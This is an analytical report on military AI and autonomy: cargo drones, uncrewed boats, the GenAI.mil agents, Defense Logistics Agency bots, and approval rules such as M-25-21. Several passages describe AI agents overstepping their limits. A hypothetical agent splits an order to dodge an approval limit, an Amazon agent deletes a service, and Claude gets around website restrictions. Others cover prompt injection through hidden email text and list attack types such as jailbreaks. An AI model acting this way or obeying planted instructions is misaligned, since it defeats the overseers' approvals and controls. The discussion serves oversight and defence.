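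The Royal Navy's drone has the clearest record of progress. One person pilots it remotely while another monitors the command unit, and it can fly manually or to set waypoints (Royal Navy, 2025). In September 2025 its maker welcomed its British "Release to Service" in a Royal Navy announcement (Royal Navy, 2025), while the carrier strike group was still evaluating it. By the following summer Willett, in *UK works to develop new Malloy UAV capabilities on Firecrest deployment*, described the drone, the T-150B, as operational. The navy was using it to carry loads of up to 60 kilograms between ships off Norway and testing a 15-metre drop-down cable that might let it deliver without landing. In August 2026 the patrol ship HMS Trent flew one in the Caribbean, a first for ships of its type.

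On the 2025 deployment, the drones made nearly 150 deck landings in a little over 20 hours of flying, or about eight minutes per landing. The Royal Navy did not report how many attempts failed. Even if none did, that would not rule out a failure rate of one landing in 50, since a drone with that rate would still have about a 5% chance of completing 150 in a row. Estimating a mishap rate for routine use would take many more flights, in both good and bad weather.

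These trials took place during exercises, training and patrols. They support the Australian judgement that cargo flights in permissive settings would come soon, but they are weak evidence about deliveries under fire.

### Rules at sea and in the air

The International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea (COLREGS) apply to all vessels on the high seas, including uncrewed naval vessels. When two powered vessels are crossing, the one that has the other on its right must keep out of the way, and the other should hold its course and speed. Programmers can turn this into a fixed rule fairly easily.

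Other parts of the regulations are harder to program. Every vessel must keep a proper lookout "by sight and hearing", so an uncrewed boat needs cameras and microphones, or a person ashore with a reliable link to them. The crossing rule also deals with two vessels at a time. If one ferry approaches from the right and another from the left, the boat may have to turn for the first while holding its course for the second. A sailor would probably slow down early to avoid the problem. The regulations call for that kind of ordinary good seamanship, and they require a vessel to depart from the usual rules when necessary to avoid immediate danger.

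The low-profile vessel's shape also makes it hard for other crews to see and avoid. In peacetime, Marines can reduce the risk with lights, radio warnings and escorts. At Naha, in Okinawa, they had to coordinate with the port and safety boats. In wartime, a commander may want the boat dark and silent, and would then be accepting a risk on behalf of any fishing crew in its path.

The Royal Australian Navy wants to explore using AI to improve compliance with COLREGS, the international rules for preventing collisions at sea. AI could plausibly help in routine encounters, since software doesn't get tired on a night watch. The Navy requires its uncrewed systems to meet safety regulations whether or not AI helps.

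The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) controls civil airspace in the United States. To fly larger drones, military units need FAA authorisation and must issue a notice warning other pilots about each flight. Drones that fly beyond the operator's sight need proven technology to detect and avoid other aircraft. The FAA generally confines larger drones to restricted or military airspace, and Beger notes that this prevents crews from practising at full range.

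The TRV-150C avoids much of this because it flies low, at about 400 feet. It still flies well beyond the operator's sight. At 9 kilometres, a drone two metres wide is smaller than the finest detail a person with normal eyesight can make out. Beger also found that arranging flights with the FAA took expertise that the operators' training did not include. The problem will grow with the larger cargo drones the Marines plan, which will fly higher and farther.

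The U.S. Marine Corps says it also waived one of its own rules in 2024, letting approved units operate and maintain the TRV-150C drone as a Group 2 system. The military groups drones by weight, altitude and speed, and the TRV-150C belongs in Group 3. It can weigh 245 pounds loaded, while Group 2 is normally limited to 55. Under the waiver, Marines could fly the drone alongside their usual jobs instead of becoming full-time drone operators. The waiver was meant to let units experiment and give feedback, so it is a poor basis for permanent use.

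### When a vehicle breaks up or goes missing

Some of Australia's main military training areas lie in or beside places such as the Great Barrier Reef. The Australian Navy therefore requires craft to keep environmental risk low even when they fail, and all craft must comply with its Maritime Activities Environmental Management Plan.

For a cargo boat, that requirement affects decisions before departure. A boat carrying five tons of food is mostly a navigation hazard if it drifts onto a reef, but five tons of diesel could poison the reef. A supply officer could send the fuel by a longer route in deeper water, divide it among several sealed tanks or use a crewed ship that can respond to a leak. Engineers could fit a beacon that switches on when the hull floods. Each measure costs money, and the beacon would also help an enemy find the wreck.

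The safe response to lost contact depends on where the boat is when the link fails. An instruction to stop the engine and wait is harmless in open water, but near a reef it could let the boat drift ashore. The Navy's strategy sets no figure for acceptable risk, which leaves that judgement to the people who approve each voyage.

### Fewer people in danger, more work on the ground

An uncrewed boat lets a commander take risks that would be hard to justify with a crew aboard. *Unmanned Naval Fleet Bolsters Marine Corps Force Design in Pacific* (2026) makes this case and suggests sending several vessels on parallel routes to complicate an enemy's targeting. Suppose each boat has an 80% chance of arriving. If one boat carries all the cargo, the unit has a 20% chance of getting nothing. Splitting the cargo across three boats cuts that chance to 0.8%, but also lowers the chance that all of it arrives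 from 80% to 51%. These figures assume that the boats fail independently, and jamming that affects all three would undo much of the benefit.

The same article reports that the vessels can move in waves of up to 30 feet. The Defense Innovation Unit asked only for "moderately rough seas", which is probably a better guide for planners. Unloading may set a lower limit, because nobody can lift ammunition into a rubber boat in 30-foot waves. Marines at Okinawa were preparing for a six-week course on handling small rubber boats so that they could unload the vessel where there is no port, and they were swimming daily to build confidence in the water. The crossing no longer puts a crew at risk, but the people who unload the vessel may be exposed to both the sea and the enemy.

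Cargo drones shift work in a similar way. Beger describes a structure in which each logistics battalion has 13 operators and five maintainers for a planned six drones. Together the six can lift 720 pounds at a time. They would need at least 56 flights, or more than nine per drone, to deliver the 3,000 litres of water that 200 people need each day, which a single truck could carry. The drones are much better suited to delivering a few radio batteries, or a spare part that would otherwise require a helicopter. The Royal Navy's stated aim is to free its helicopters for other work.

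Repairs are a weaker point. The battalion Beger consulted, one of the first to get the drone, did not use its assigned maintainers because nobody had trained them on it. Operators could do basic upkeep, but the battalion had to send the drone back to its manufacturer in Maryland for anything more serious. In a Pacific war, returning broken drones would add to the load on the supply network they were bought to relieve. The Marine Corps planned to keep 24 of its 179 drones as spares, which would cover early losses but not a long campaign.

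Operators learned to fly the drone in a 40-hour course followed by about eight hours of training with their unit. The battalion found this enough for flying but not for detailed mission planning. Storage was also a burden, since six crated drones fill about 410 cubic feet and their 48 batteries need somewhere to charge. Beger's account relies heavily on one battalion and dates from December 2024, so some of these problems may have eased since.

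Beger also found that earlier planning had neglected how the drones would fit aboard ships, where space and power are scarce. The 2026 trial at sea, which required separate certification for the batteries, began to address this. The Marine Corps is considering such matters earlier for the low-profile vessel, while it is still a prototype. Saronic's agreement covers support for planning how Marines would operate, staff, train on and maintain the boat.

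## Office work, language models and software agents

Every drone battery and training course requires paperwork to request it, approve the money and record the result. Software can draft the text, copy data between forms, or choose which steps to take on its own. Officials sometimes call all of these programs "bots", but people's opportunities to stop a mistake differ greatly between them.

### One purchase, three kinds of software

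Suppose a battalion office needs 20 headsets at $60 each, or $1,200 in total, and an officer must approve any purchase above $1,000. Normally a clerk writes the request, the officer approves it and a buyer places the order.

If a language model drafts the request, the clerk types a few notes and gets back a paragraph explaining why the office needs headsets. The paragraph might falsely state that the old ones failed a safety inspection. The clerk can delete that sentence before sending the request, and the officer can still refuse the request. The model cannot buy anything because it has no access to the purchasing system.

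After the officer approves the request, a script copies the item number, quantity and price into the purchasing system exactly as its programmer specified, a method known as robotic process automation. The script will not fabricate an inspection, but it also copies implausible entries without flagging them. If it keeps only the digits in the quantity box and the clerk has typed "20 (2 boxes of 10)", it will order 20,210 headsets for about $1.2 million instead of the 20 the officer approved. A programmer can prevent this with a rule that stops any order whose total differs from the approved sum.

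An agent gets a goal, such as obtaining 20 headsets by Friday. It might check the stock list, find none, compare suppliers, fill in the request and send it to the officer. If the officer is away until Monday, the agent might instead place two orders of ten headsets at $600 each, with each order below the approval limit. Federal purchasing rules forbid splitting a purchase to avoid a limit, and an experienced clerk would know that. Nobody could reject this step beforehand because nobody had planned it. The officer's approval protects the battalion only if the purchasing system blocks every order from the agent, however small, until the officer approves it.

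### GenAI.mil and its users

Most US military office staff can now use language models through GenAI.mil, a website that the Pentagon opened in December 2025 to about 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors. The site first offered Google's Gemini. According to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026), versions of Grok and OpenAI's ChatGPT were added on 31 August 2026. The Pentagon had also planned to add Anthropic's Claude, but Anthropic wanted contract terms that would rule out mass surveillance of Americans and use in lethal autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon designated the company a "supply-chain risk". A federal judge ruled in August that the designation was illegal.

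With three models available, users can get "a first, second and third opinion", according to the Air Force Personnel Center's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*. Comparing answers may help users catch an invented fact, since the models may not all invent the same one. It will help much less if the user gives all three the same out-of-date pay table.

Officials have counted GenAI.mil users in different ways. In April 2026 Jacob Glassman, a deputy assistant secretary, spoke of more than 1.2 million "discrete users", according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents* (2026). By June the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, was claiming 1.5 million people "using AI every day", according to DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says* (2026). Two weeks later the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence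 Office, or CDAO (2026), wrote that over 1.6 million "have used" the platform, which would include anyone who logged in only once.

James Mazol, a deputy under secretary, said in September that about 1.7 million people had used the platform and about half a million seemed to use generative AI "pretty much every day" (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*). Half a million is about one in six of the department's personnel, so Michael was probably describing everyone who had ever tried the platform.

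That same week, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported a top official's much higher figure. The figure conflicts with Mazol's total, because the number of people who used the platform in one week cannot exceed the number who have ever used it. Mazol's total may have been old, since *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (Kelley, 2026) had reported nearly the same number at the start of July, before ChatGPT was added. Or the 2 million may count visits instead of people. Mazol's estimate of half a million regular users is more useful for judging how far office work has changed, though it is rough.

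### Reports to Congress

Staff use the platform for job descriptions, travel forms and other routine writing. Officials often cite reports to Congress as an example. Congress required 500 reports from the department in 2000 and about 1,400 in 2020, according to GAO data cited by Fortune (2026). Michael said that AI could draft in five hours a report that would otherwise take 200 hours of staff time.

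If that were true of all 1,400 reports, the department would save 273,000 hours a year, equal to the work of about 130 full-time employees. But Michael gave the figures as an illustration and did not describe a trial, and it is unclear whether the five hours include checking. Members of Congress use such reports to oversee the department and set its budget. A draft that reported 4 late ships instead of 14 could mislead them, and the error would be hard to notice if the draft was otherwise well written.

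Glassman described a team that had lost staff and used GenAI.mil for a required report. The team came back about a week later and said the report was the best it had written in five years. The team was judging its own work, and Glassman did not name the report, so outsiders cannot compare it with earlier ones. Glassman also acknowledged that the department had lost "some really, really good people" through its resignation programme, some of whom might have spotted a wrong figure.

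Glassman also doubted that there would be "cold, hard metrics" for the gains, and compared measuring them to measuring what Microsoft Word saved over typewriters. That is too pessimistic for reports to Congress, because the department could record the hours spent on 20 reports with AI and 20 similar ones without it, then have people outside the teams count the errors in both.

### Counting the agents

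Google added a tool called Agent Designer to GenAI.mil in March 2026, as Kelly (2026), a Google vice president, announced. The tool builds agents for tasks that users describe in ordinary language. In *Launch of Agent Designer*, the Department of War promised agents that could perform multistep tasks, take in data from various sources and "be shared with teams for immediate deployment".

Users had built over 103,000 agents by mid-April, a Pentagon official said in Breaking Defense's *Pentagon workers vibe-code 100,000 AI ‘agents’ to use on unclassified networks* (2026). The official also counted more than 1.1 million sessions (one person using one agent once), or about 11 per agent since the launch. By mid-April, users ran about 180,000 sessions a week, an average of fewer than two per agent, though popular agents can have thousands each. Many of the rest were probably experiments that their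 makers tried a few times and dropped.

The best official count for a later date is CDAO's report on 26 June that users had deployed "hundreds of thousands" of agents in the platform's first six months. *How to scale agents across defense and national security agencies*, a Defense One page sponsored by Google, gives a figure of more than half a million. CDAO's wording is consistent with that figure but does not confirm it. Neither figure shows how many agents are still in use.

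Not every program in these totals acts on its own. Some of the most popular agents draft estimates of what an operation will require, or after-action reports, which record the lessons of an exercise or operation. A person should review the draft before submitting it, much as the clerk checks a drafted headset request. Other agents analyse images or financial data. An agent that can answer emails or update software needs closer control.

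Sharing agents adds a further problem. A sergeant who builds an agent for a supply spreadsheet may know that it ignores any item without a part number, but a colleague who receives the agent a month later may not know this and will take its list of shortages as complete.

Michael pointed to written policies and "guardrails", and compared the rules for GenAI.mil to those for a web browser. The comparison suits a chat window, where the main risk is typing in something forbidden or believing a bad answer, but it is less convincing for an agent that acts on what it reads. Training has also lagged behind use. CDAO offered free training to all employees at the platform's launch, but by June 50,000 had signed up, about 3% of the 1.5 million users Michael claimed, and there was a waiting list. *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon’s AI Transformation* (Collins, 2026) reports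 that the department has since put technical experts into units such as the 82nd Airborne Division to help them adopt the tools.

### Permissions and identities

An agent's permissions determine what it can read, change or send. The headset agent needs to read the stock list and the suppliers' catalogues and to save a draft order. If its account cannot release orders, it cannot split the purchase, whatever it plans. A written instruction to wait for the officer is a weaker safeguard because the agent may misread it or find a way around it.

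Breaking Defense reports that an Amazon agent called Kiro purportedly upgraded a software service by deleting it and starting again, which caused a 13-hour outage. The agent could do this without asking anyone. In October 2026 Anthropic reported, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, that Claude had acted in unintended ways on real websites, including government ones, mostly by getting around restrictions that should have stopped it.

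Agents also read text written by outsiders. A supplier's email might contain an instruction, hidden in white type, to approve the attached invoice. Language models cannot reliably distinguish such instructions from their user's. An agent that can read email but cannot approve invoices would do little harm if it followed the instruction.

An agent's identity is the account it acts under. If the headset agent logs in as the clerk, it can do everything the clerk can, and the purchasing records will show that the clerk placed two orders at 2.14 a.m. Giving the agent its own account lets investigators tell the two apart and lets an administrator switch off the agent without locking out the clerk. The account also needs a named human owner, or the agent may keep ordering after the clerk has moved to another base.

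Separate accounts also help to keep approval an independent check. Purchasing offices have one person request a purchase and another approve it so that each can catch the other's mistakes or fraud. If the clerk and the officer both hand their part to the same agent, the order gets both signatures without anyone having checked it.

The agents on GenAI.mil have an authority to operate at Impact Level 5, the highest level for sensitive unclassified data. An official told Breaking Defense that this "meets rigorous security controls" for handling the department's information. Such controls reduce the risk that outsiders will read or alter the data, but they are weak evidence that an agent will order the right headset or that its maker has given it only the access it needs. Accuracy and limits on access will matter more as agents reach secret networks. Michael said in March that the department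 would start with unclassified work and "then we'll get to classified and top secret" (Bloomberg Government, *Google to Provide Pentagon With AI Agents for Unclassified Work*, 2026).

### The Defense Logistics Agency's "digital employees"

The Defense Logistics Agency buys and distributes supplies for all the US military services. Its chief information officer said in September 2026 that nearly 200 "agentic-AI bots" were already running autonomously (Konkel, 2026, *‘Digital employees’ are coming to the Defense Logistics Agency*).

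The Defense Logistics Agency's earlier bots were scripts. By May 2020 it had launched 82 of them in a year and credited them with saving more than 200,000 hours of labour, according to i360Gov's *For the Defense Logistics Agency, it's all about the RPAs*. That averages over 2,400 hours per script, more than one person's working year. Some time later the agency had over 120 scripts and was developing about 40 a year, according to ExecutiveGov.

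The nearly 200 bots of 2026 are therefore probably a newer group that the agency counts separately from its scripts, and "agentic AI" usually involves a language model. But agencies also relabel old software, and some of the 200 may combine the two methods. For example, a language model could read a customer's email and a script could then look up the order. The total does not show how many bots use scripts, language models or both.

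Confirmed uses of agents at the agency include customer service and computer infrastructure. In GovCIO Media's *AI’s Impact on Warfighting Starts With Logistics*, Adarryl Roberts, the chief information officer, compared the agency to Amazon, with customers calling to ask "Hey, where's my package?" Help-desk staff may have to search 24 or 25 systems for the answer. Virtual agents now let customers find out without speaking to anyone.

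An agent that tracks packages needs permission to read the tracking systems but not to change them. Its worst error would be a wrong delivery date, which is a nuisance for office chairs and more serious for a helicopter part. An agent that could redirect packages would need tighter limits and a supervisor who is told about each change. "Running autonomously" could describe either agent, whether a person reviews its results every morning or only after a customer complains. The number of bots, whether 150 or 200, matters less than which systems each one can change, whose account it uses and who is responsible for it.

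Roberts has described AI as a "digital employee" that works around the clock, according to FedScoop's *DLA's Adarryl Roberts on the power of connected automation and AI*. The phrase is slightly misleading, because a human employee who receives an odd instruction can call a supervisor, while an agent does so only if somebody has built in that step. Roberts has also been more cautious. Mahoney (2026) reported in *DLA CIO discusses logistics, where AI potential meets reality* that he told an industry panel, "Not every problem is an AI problem". If people can write down the whole rule for a task, a script is cheaper and easier to test than AI, and it uses far less computing power, which the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, expects to run short.

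### What Marines may enter and must check

In January 2026 the U.S. Marine Corps made GenAI.mil its standard platform for generative AI. The Corps' *Enterprise Generative Artificial Intelligence Availability and Governance* (2026) lets Marines, civilians and contractors use it on government equipment. They may enter controlled unclassified information, which the government must protect even though it is not classified. They may not enter classified information, health information or anything that identifies a person.

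Users can easily overlook the ban on personal information because the government often treats such information as a kind of controlled unclassified information. A clerk may use GenAI.mil for the headset request but may not paste in a corporal's application for a housing allowance. Deleting the corporal's name may not make the application anonymous if it mentions newborn twins and only one corporal in the battalion has them.

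The Corps' guidance of December 2024, NAVMC 5239.1, stays in effect until the Corps replaces it or absorbs it into policy. It already required users to distrust and verify the output, and to take responsibility for it once they accept it. The January message makes the user "accountable for any products derived from the system", whether or not the user accepted them. That wording fits an agent better, because an agent might send an order before the clerk has seen it.

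The guidance also makes U.S. Marine Corps users responsible for labelling any document made wholly or partly with generative AI, yet it lets them use their "best judgment" on whether to add a citation. This makes the rule hard to apply, since one clerk might label every email while another labels nothing. A label on the headset request would be useful because the approving officer might then ask to see the inspection report.

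Users should expect no privacy in what they type. They remain responsible for whatever they enter into a public AI website, and the officials in charge of a body of data must approve its release before anyone uses it outside the department's networks.

The guidance also discourages commanders from banning generative AI and tells them to register all their AI tools and identify who develops, owns and uses each one. Developers must test a system in a controlled environment and keep testing it, because the same prompt can produce different answers on different days. They must also document where the training data came from. Anyone who wants to build or buy a separate generative AI tool now needs approval from the Deputy Commandant for Information, but other tools that already meet the requirements may stay in use.

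These rules are older than Agent Designer and seem to assume that developers are a small group of specialists. The January message still listed agents as a future feature. A corporal who quickly builds an agent and shares it with the supply office is arguably both a developer and a system owner, and therefore responsible for testing and record-keeping. Few corporals will know this, and a register of every such experiment would be unmanageable. The Corps could sensibly require registration once an agent has a second user or can change an official record.

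### Promotion, pay and medical care

Michael defended the platform partly by noting that its users were "the average employee" and not "the warfighters in Central Command". Office mistakes are less likely to kill people, and staff can correct many of them, but some affect a person's career or health before anyone notices.

Suppose a promotion board must consider 500 records of 30 pages each, and a language model summarizes each record in a paragraph. If the model omits a sergeant's commendation, the board may mark the sergeant down without knowing that anything is missing. If software also ranks the records and the board reads only the top 100, the ranking eliminates the other 400 candidates before any member opens their files, even though the board signs the final list.

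A wrong pay code might cut a corporal's housing allowance by $800 a month. After six months the service can repay the missing $4,800, but by then the corporal may have lost the apartment. A script that applies the same wrong code to everyone who moved in June could do this to hundreds of families, though the pattern would make the fault easier to find. In a clinic, software that sorts referrals could put a patient with a suspected tumour in the routine queue, and correcting the error later would not undo the weeks of delay.

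In April 2025 the White House budget office's memorandum M-25-21 replaced the categories of rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI with a single one, "high-impact AI". Federal agencies must manage the risks of AI more strictly when its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. An agency could therefore argue that the stricter rules don't cover software that merely supports the person who decides. The Office of Personnel Management, which oversees the federal civilian workforce, reasoned similarly in August 2026, when it said that AI used to support the evaluation of job applicants probably falls outside the high-impact category, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026). Military promotions follow separate rules, but the promotion board shows the weakness of this argument, because its members may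 have read only the summaries that are officially there to support them.

### The pilot for classified information

Original classification, the first decision to protect a piece of information, has historically belonged to designated officials. Other staff then apply that decision whenever the information appears in a new document. For example, an official might decide that a submarine's maximum depth is secret, and a clerk would mark every later report that mentions it.

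On 5 October 2026 Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered a small-scale trial, within six months, of the Automated Classification Management Environment (ACME), a set of AI tools developed by the Air Force. The Air Force's top civilian official leads the trial. If the trial succeeds, ACME will become "the single, digital authoritative reference" for all the department's original classification decisions, according to the memo that Lawrence reported. By late November the department was rolling out the system, according to Federal News Network's *DoD rolls out new system to improve classified information handling* (2026).

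It is unclear who makes the final decision in the pilot. A "reference" could be a database where officials record their decisions and the software finds the right one for each document, which would leave the original decision with a person. But the memo also refers to an "automated security classification capability", which could mean that the software decides and officials step in only when they disagree. In the submarine example, an official would set the rule about depth in the first case, but in the second the software might set it without anyone checking it.

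The department has good reasons to want help. An Air Force notice in August described high error rates and frequent over-classification in the current system, and a backlog of roughly 140 million paper pages. Reading that backlog at one minute a page would take more than 1,100 working years. If people keep the final say, they will have to decide by category and check samples, because they cannot review every page.

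Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, agreed that over-classification is a real problem and that most information is not especially sensitive. But he warned that AI could also misclassify information faster than people do. If software wrongly cleared one page in 10,000 of the backlog, it would expose 14,000 pages. Wrongly releasing a page is harder to correct than wrongly withholding it, because officials cannot recall a page that an adversary has already copied. One reasonable rule would let the software keep pages secret without prior approval, subject to later review, but require a person to approve each category for release.

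Wallin also warned that harmless documents can become sensitive in combination. A fuel order, a notice cancelling a crew's leave and a booking for a harbour pilot may each look routine, but together they could reveal when a ship will sail. An official who reviews one page at a time would probably miss this. Software that compares each page with everything already released might do better, but only if it was designed to do so and can search the older records.

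## Approving, testing and restricting support systems

Sampling released pages or reading an agent's orders can catch mistakes once software is in use. Before that, someone has to decide whether a military service should use the software at all, for which task and within what limits. In the United States, that decision usually involves several officials and two largely separate reviews, one of the software's security and the other of what it does and whom it could harm.

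### From proposal to withdrawal

The first step in approving an AI system is to sort the proposal by risk. The White House budget director's memo M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), bases this sorting on consequences and requires extra checks for high-impact AI. Suppose a squadron wants a model that monitors vibration in its helicopters' gearboxes and sends an alert when one may be cracked. The model is high-impact if mechanics will open a gearbox only when an alert arrives, because the alert is then a principal basis for a safety decision. If they will also keep inspecting every gearbox after 50 hours of flight, the squadron can argue that the model only adds inspections. Two squadrons could therefore put the same model in different categories.

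Testers then run the model on recordings that its developers have never used. *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026), a paper by a US Navy engineering officer, reports that a Pentagon test manual requires the government's test data to be independent of the contractor's training data. Otherwise the model might score well by recognising gearboxes from its training data. The number of cracked gearboxes in the test matters more than the total. If the model catches all of 59 cracks, testers can be 95% confident that it catches at least 95% of cracks like those. Adding recordings of healthy gearboxes would not change that figure. Few squadrons have 59 cracked gearboxes, so testers may have to cut cracks into old ones, and a gearbox with an artificial crack may not vibrate like one with a real crack.

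Vendors often keep their code secret, in which case M-25-21 allows an agency to test the model by querying it and observing its answers. The agency must also write an impact assessment that covers the model's purpose, data, costs and likely harms. Someone in the agency who had no part in developing the model must review it.

The authority to operate comes from the security review. Security staff work out what the system connects to and how much damage would follow if someone read, altered or blocked its data. They choose protective controls to match, check that the controls work and report the remaining weaknesses. An authorising official then either refuses the system or allows it onto the network, often for a fixed period or with conditions. The Department of Defense's *AI Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* adapts this process to AI, from purchase to disposal. An accurate model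 can fail the review because it sends flight data over an unprotected link, and passing does not show that a model will detect cracks. Vought treats accepting the risk of an AI use as a separate decision that does not replace the authorisation.

Under the Marine Corps' *Announcement of Enterprise Artificial Intelligence, Data, and Software Information Resource Manual* (2026), a tool that stays within the authorisation of an approved platform, such as GenAI.mil or Maven, inherits the platform's protections and needs no further cybersecurity action. Each specific use of personal or health information still needs its own privacy assessment and approval, whatever the platform. That check has become more important since the Department of War (2026) ordered all its components to open more of their data to AI.

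Even good tests leave some risk, and a named official has to accept it. M-25-21 requires that official to sign the impact assessment after receiving the independent reviewer's comments. The Pentagon's general safety standard, Military Standard 882E, rates each hazard by severity and probability, and more senior officials must accept the larger risks. A missed crack that could kill a crew but is only remotely likely counts as a "serious" risk. The department's purchasing rules require a programme executive officer, who oversees a group of programmes, to accept a risk at that level, and do not allow the squadron's commander to do so.

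Someone has to keep checking the model after approval. If the squadron changes to a thicker oil, healthy gearboxes may vibrate differently and the original test may no longer apply. M-25-21 requires monitoring that can detect such changes, and the agency must safely stop any high-impact use that does not meet the memo's minimum practices. Stopping the gearbox model is harder than stopping a program that drafts letters. If the squadron has given up its 50-hour inspections, switching off the alerts could be dangerous because it would leave no inspections at all. The squadron should agree on a fallback before the first alert and keep enough trained inspectors to use it.

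### Appendix F of the Marine Corps plan

Appendix F of the Marine Corps AI Implementation Plan of April 2025 prohibits some uses of AI and defines two categories that need extra care. AI is safety-impacting if its output drives actions or decisions that could significantly affect safety. It is rights-impacting if its output is a principal basis for decisions on a person's rights, opportunities or access to services. A system can be both.

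The prohibitions rest on the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024), which accompanied a presidential memorandum called NSM-25. Several of them concern intelligence, immigration or nuclear weapons. Those closest to support work bar agencies from using AI to:

- disadvantage someone unlawfully because of race, sex, religion or disability
- infer a person's emotional state, except for a lawful and justified reason such as the health of staff who have consented
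- infer a person's religion or politics from biometric data alone.

For example, a commander could not install a camera that scores how resentful Marines look at morning parade, but a clinic could offer an app that looks for signs of depression if the Marines who use it agree. Testing does not make a prohibited use permissible, so even a perfectly accurate resentment score would be forbidden.

Whether a system is safety-impacting or rights-impacting depends on how people use its output. A gearbox alert is safety-impacting if mechanics rely on it, while an alert about an office printer is not. Neither is normally rights-impacting, but the same gearbox model would become so if a squadron used its alerts to judge mechanics in ways that affected their careers, for instance by marking down anyone whose gearboxes set off more than three alerts a year.

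Software that plans supply routes is safety-impacting when its output determines where trucks go, because a bad route can lead drivers into an ambush or send a heavy convoy through a crowded village. Software that only compares freight prices for office chairs is probably not safety-impacting.

Software that screens candidates for promotion is rights-impacting if its ranking decides whose records the board reads, but software that only puts each record's pages in date order is not. An experiment would help classify software that summarizes records, which is a harder case. Two boards could judge the same 50 sergeants' records, one using accurate summaries and the other using summaries that omit a commendation from ten of the records. If those ten sergeants fare noticeably worse before the second board, the summaries are a principal basis for the decision, regardless of how the board's instructions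 describe them.

### The replacement of M-24-10

Appendix F of the Marine Corps plan cites a budget office memo, M-24-10, that M-25-21 had replaced on 3 April 2025, 20 days before the date on the plan. The plan was probably still being drafted when the memo was replaced, since the Department of Defense (2024) was still developing guidance the previous winter on how to certify compliance with M-24-10 and NSM-25.

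Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* describes the new guidance as similar to the old. For Appendix F, the main change is the single high-impact category. According to ML Strategies (2025), the memo also recast each agency's chief AI officer as one of its "change agents and AI advocates". The same officer is now responsible for both promoting AI and deciding when to waive the minimum checks for a high-impact system. The officer must justify each waiver in writing, report it to the budget office within 30 days and certify every year that it is still valid.

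In some ways M-25-21 is stricter than its single category suggests. It lists uses that agencies must presume to be high-impact, including vehicle movements that could seriously injure people and decisions on pay or promotion in federal employment. An official who thinks a listed use is harmless must explain why in writing to the chief AI officer. AI can be high-impact even when a person reviews its output. People harmed by a decision must also have access to a timely human review and, where appropriate, an appeal. "Federal employment" may not include military service, but the general definition of high-impact AI covers any decision with a significant effect on access to employment, which should include a sergeant's promotion.

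The memo does not count robotic process automation as AI, so its checks would not apply to the script that ordered 20,210 headsets. It exempts small pilots that the chief AI officer certifies, though agencies must still apply the minimum practices to them where practicable. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document those practices for all other AI the memo covers.

The largest exemption is for national security systems, which the older memos also excluded (Thomson Reuters, *OMB issues first Trump 2.0-era requirements*, 2025). Federal law defines these systems mainly by function, covering intelligence work, the command and control of forces, equipment that is an integral part of a weapon, and anything critical to the direct fulfilment of military missions. It also covers systems whose information is classified at all times. But Congress excluded "routine administrative and business applications"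 from the mission-critical category, naming payroll, finance, logistics and personnel management as examples.

A support system is therefore not exempt just because a military service owns it, and it does not lose an exemption just because it does logistics. A stock database on a secret network is still a national security system. The three cases could fall on either side:

| Case | M-25-21 probably applies | Probably exempt |
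|---|---|---|
| Repair alert | An unclassified office computer analyses data downloaded after each flight | The software is built into an attack helicopter's own systems |
| Supply route | A planner schedules peacetime truck deliveries between bases | Commanders use the planner to direct convoys in an operation |
| Promotion screen | It runs on the ordinary personnel system | It runs on a secret network for a unit whose records are classified |

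The rules for the exempt systems are changing. NSPM-11, the White House memorandum of 5 June 2026, rescinded NSM-25 "and associated guidance", which removed the basis for Appendix F's prohibitions. The new governance policy was due by 3 September, and standard methods for testing national security AI were due by 3 October. As of early December, neither seems to be public, although the test methods may be classified.

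Until then, the general requirements of NSPM-11 apply, along with the department's rules on testing, safety and security. The memorandum bars the use of AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or carry out unlawful surveillance, a much shorter list than the one from 2024. It also requires contracts or other measures that prevent vendors from disabling or materially changing a system without the government's knowledge and approval. This is useful for the gearbox model because an unannounced update could invalidate months of testing. A week later, the White House issued NSPM-12, on the cybersecurity of national security systems.

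In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, accused the administration of removing guardrails and paying only "lip service" to constitutional rights. The criticism has some merit, because the old list named particular uses and the new one mostly restates broad duties. Even so, the law against discrimination does not depend on an AI memo, so discrimination that was unlawful before June is still unlawful.

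Marines should presumably keep following Appendix F, because rescinding a presidential memorandum does not automatically cancel a Marine Corps publication, and the services have to revise their own policies only after the new guidance appears. But an officer checking whether the resentment camera is still forbidden will find a plan that is based on two withdrawn documents.

### Attacks on AI and readiness inspections

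Appendix G of the Marine Corps plan treats attacks by adversaries as a separate risk from the AI's own failures. The damage can look the same, but the remedies differ. For example, a gearbox alert may miss a crack because a sensor has worked loose or because an intruder has changed the model, and better training data will help only with the loose sensor.

Test results are a less reliable guide to how a system will perform when an opponent can manipulate it. Suppose a route planner badly underestimates the danger on one road in 100. If the errors are random, a convoy that uses one road has about a 1% chance of taking a misjudged road. An enemy who can choose where the error falls will put it on the road the convoy is about to take. The planner would score 99% in both cases, so testers need people who try to deceive the system as well as a set of ordinary examples.

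Congress has required a policy on such attacks. The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025, gave the department 180 days to write one for the cybersecurity and governance of AI. According to Courtney, the act names seven threats:

- **Serialization attacks** hide harmful code in the file that stores a model, and the code runs when someone loads the file.
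- **Tampering** changes the model itself, for example so that it ignores one type of crack.
- **Data leakage** exposes private information, such as medical details from the training records.
- **Prompt injection** plants instructions in text, like the white type in the supplier's email.
- **Extraction** copies a model by sending it many questions and recording its answers.
- **Jailbreaks** talk a model out of its restrictions.
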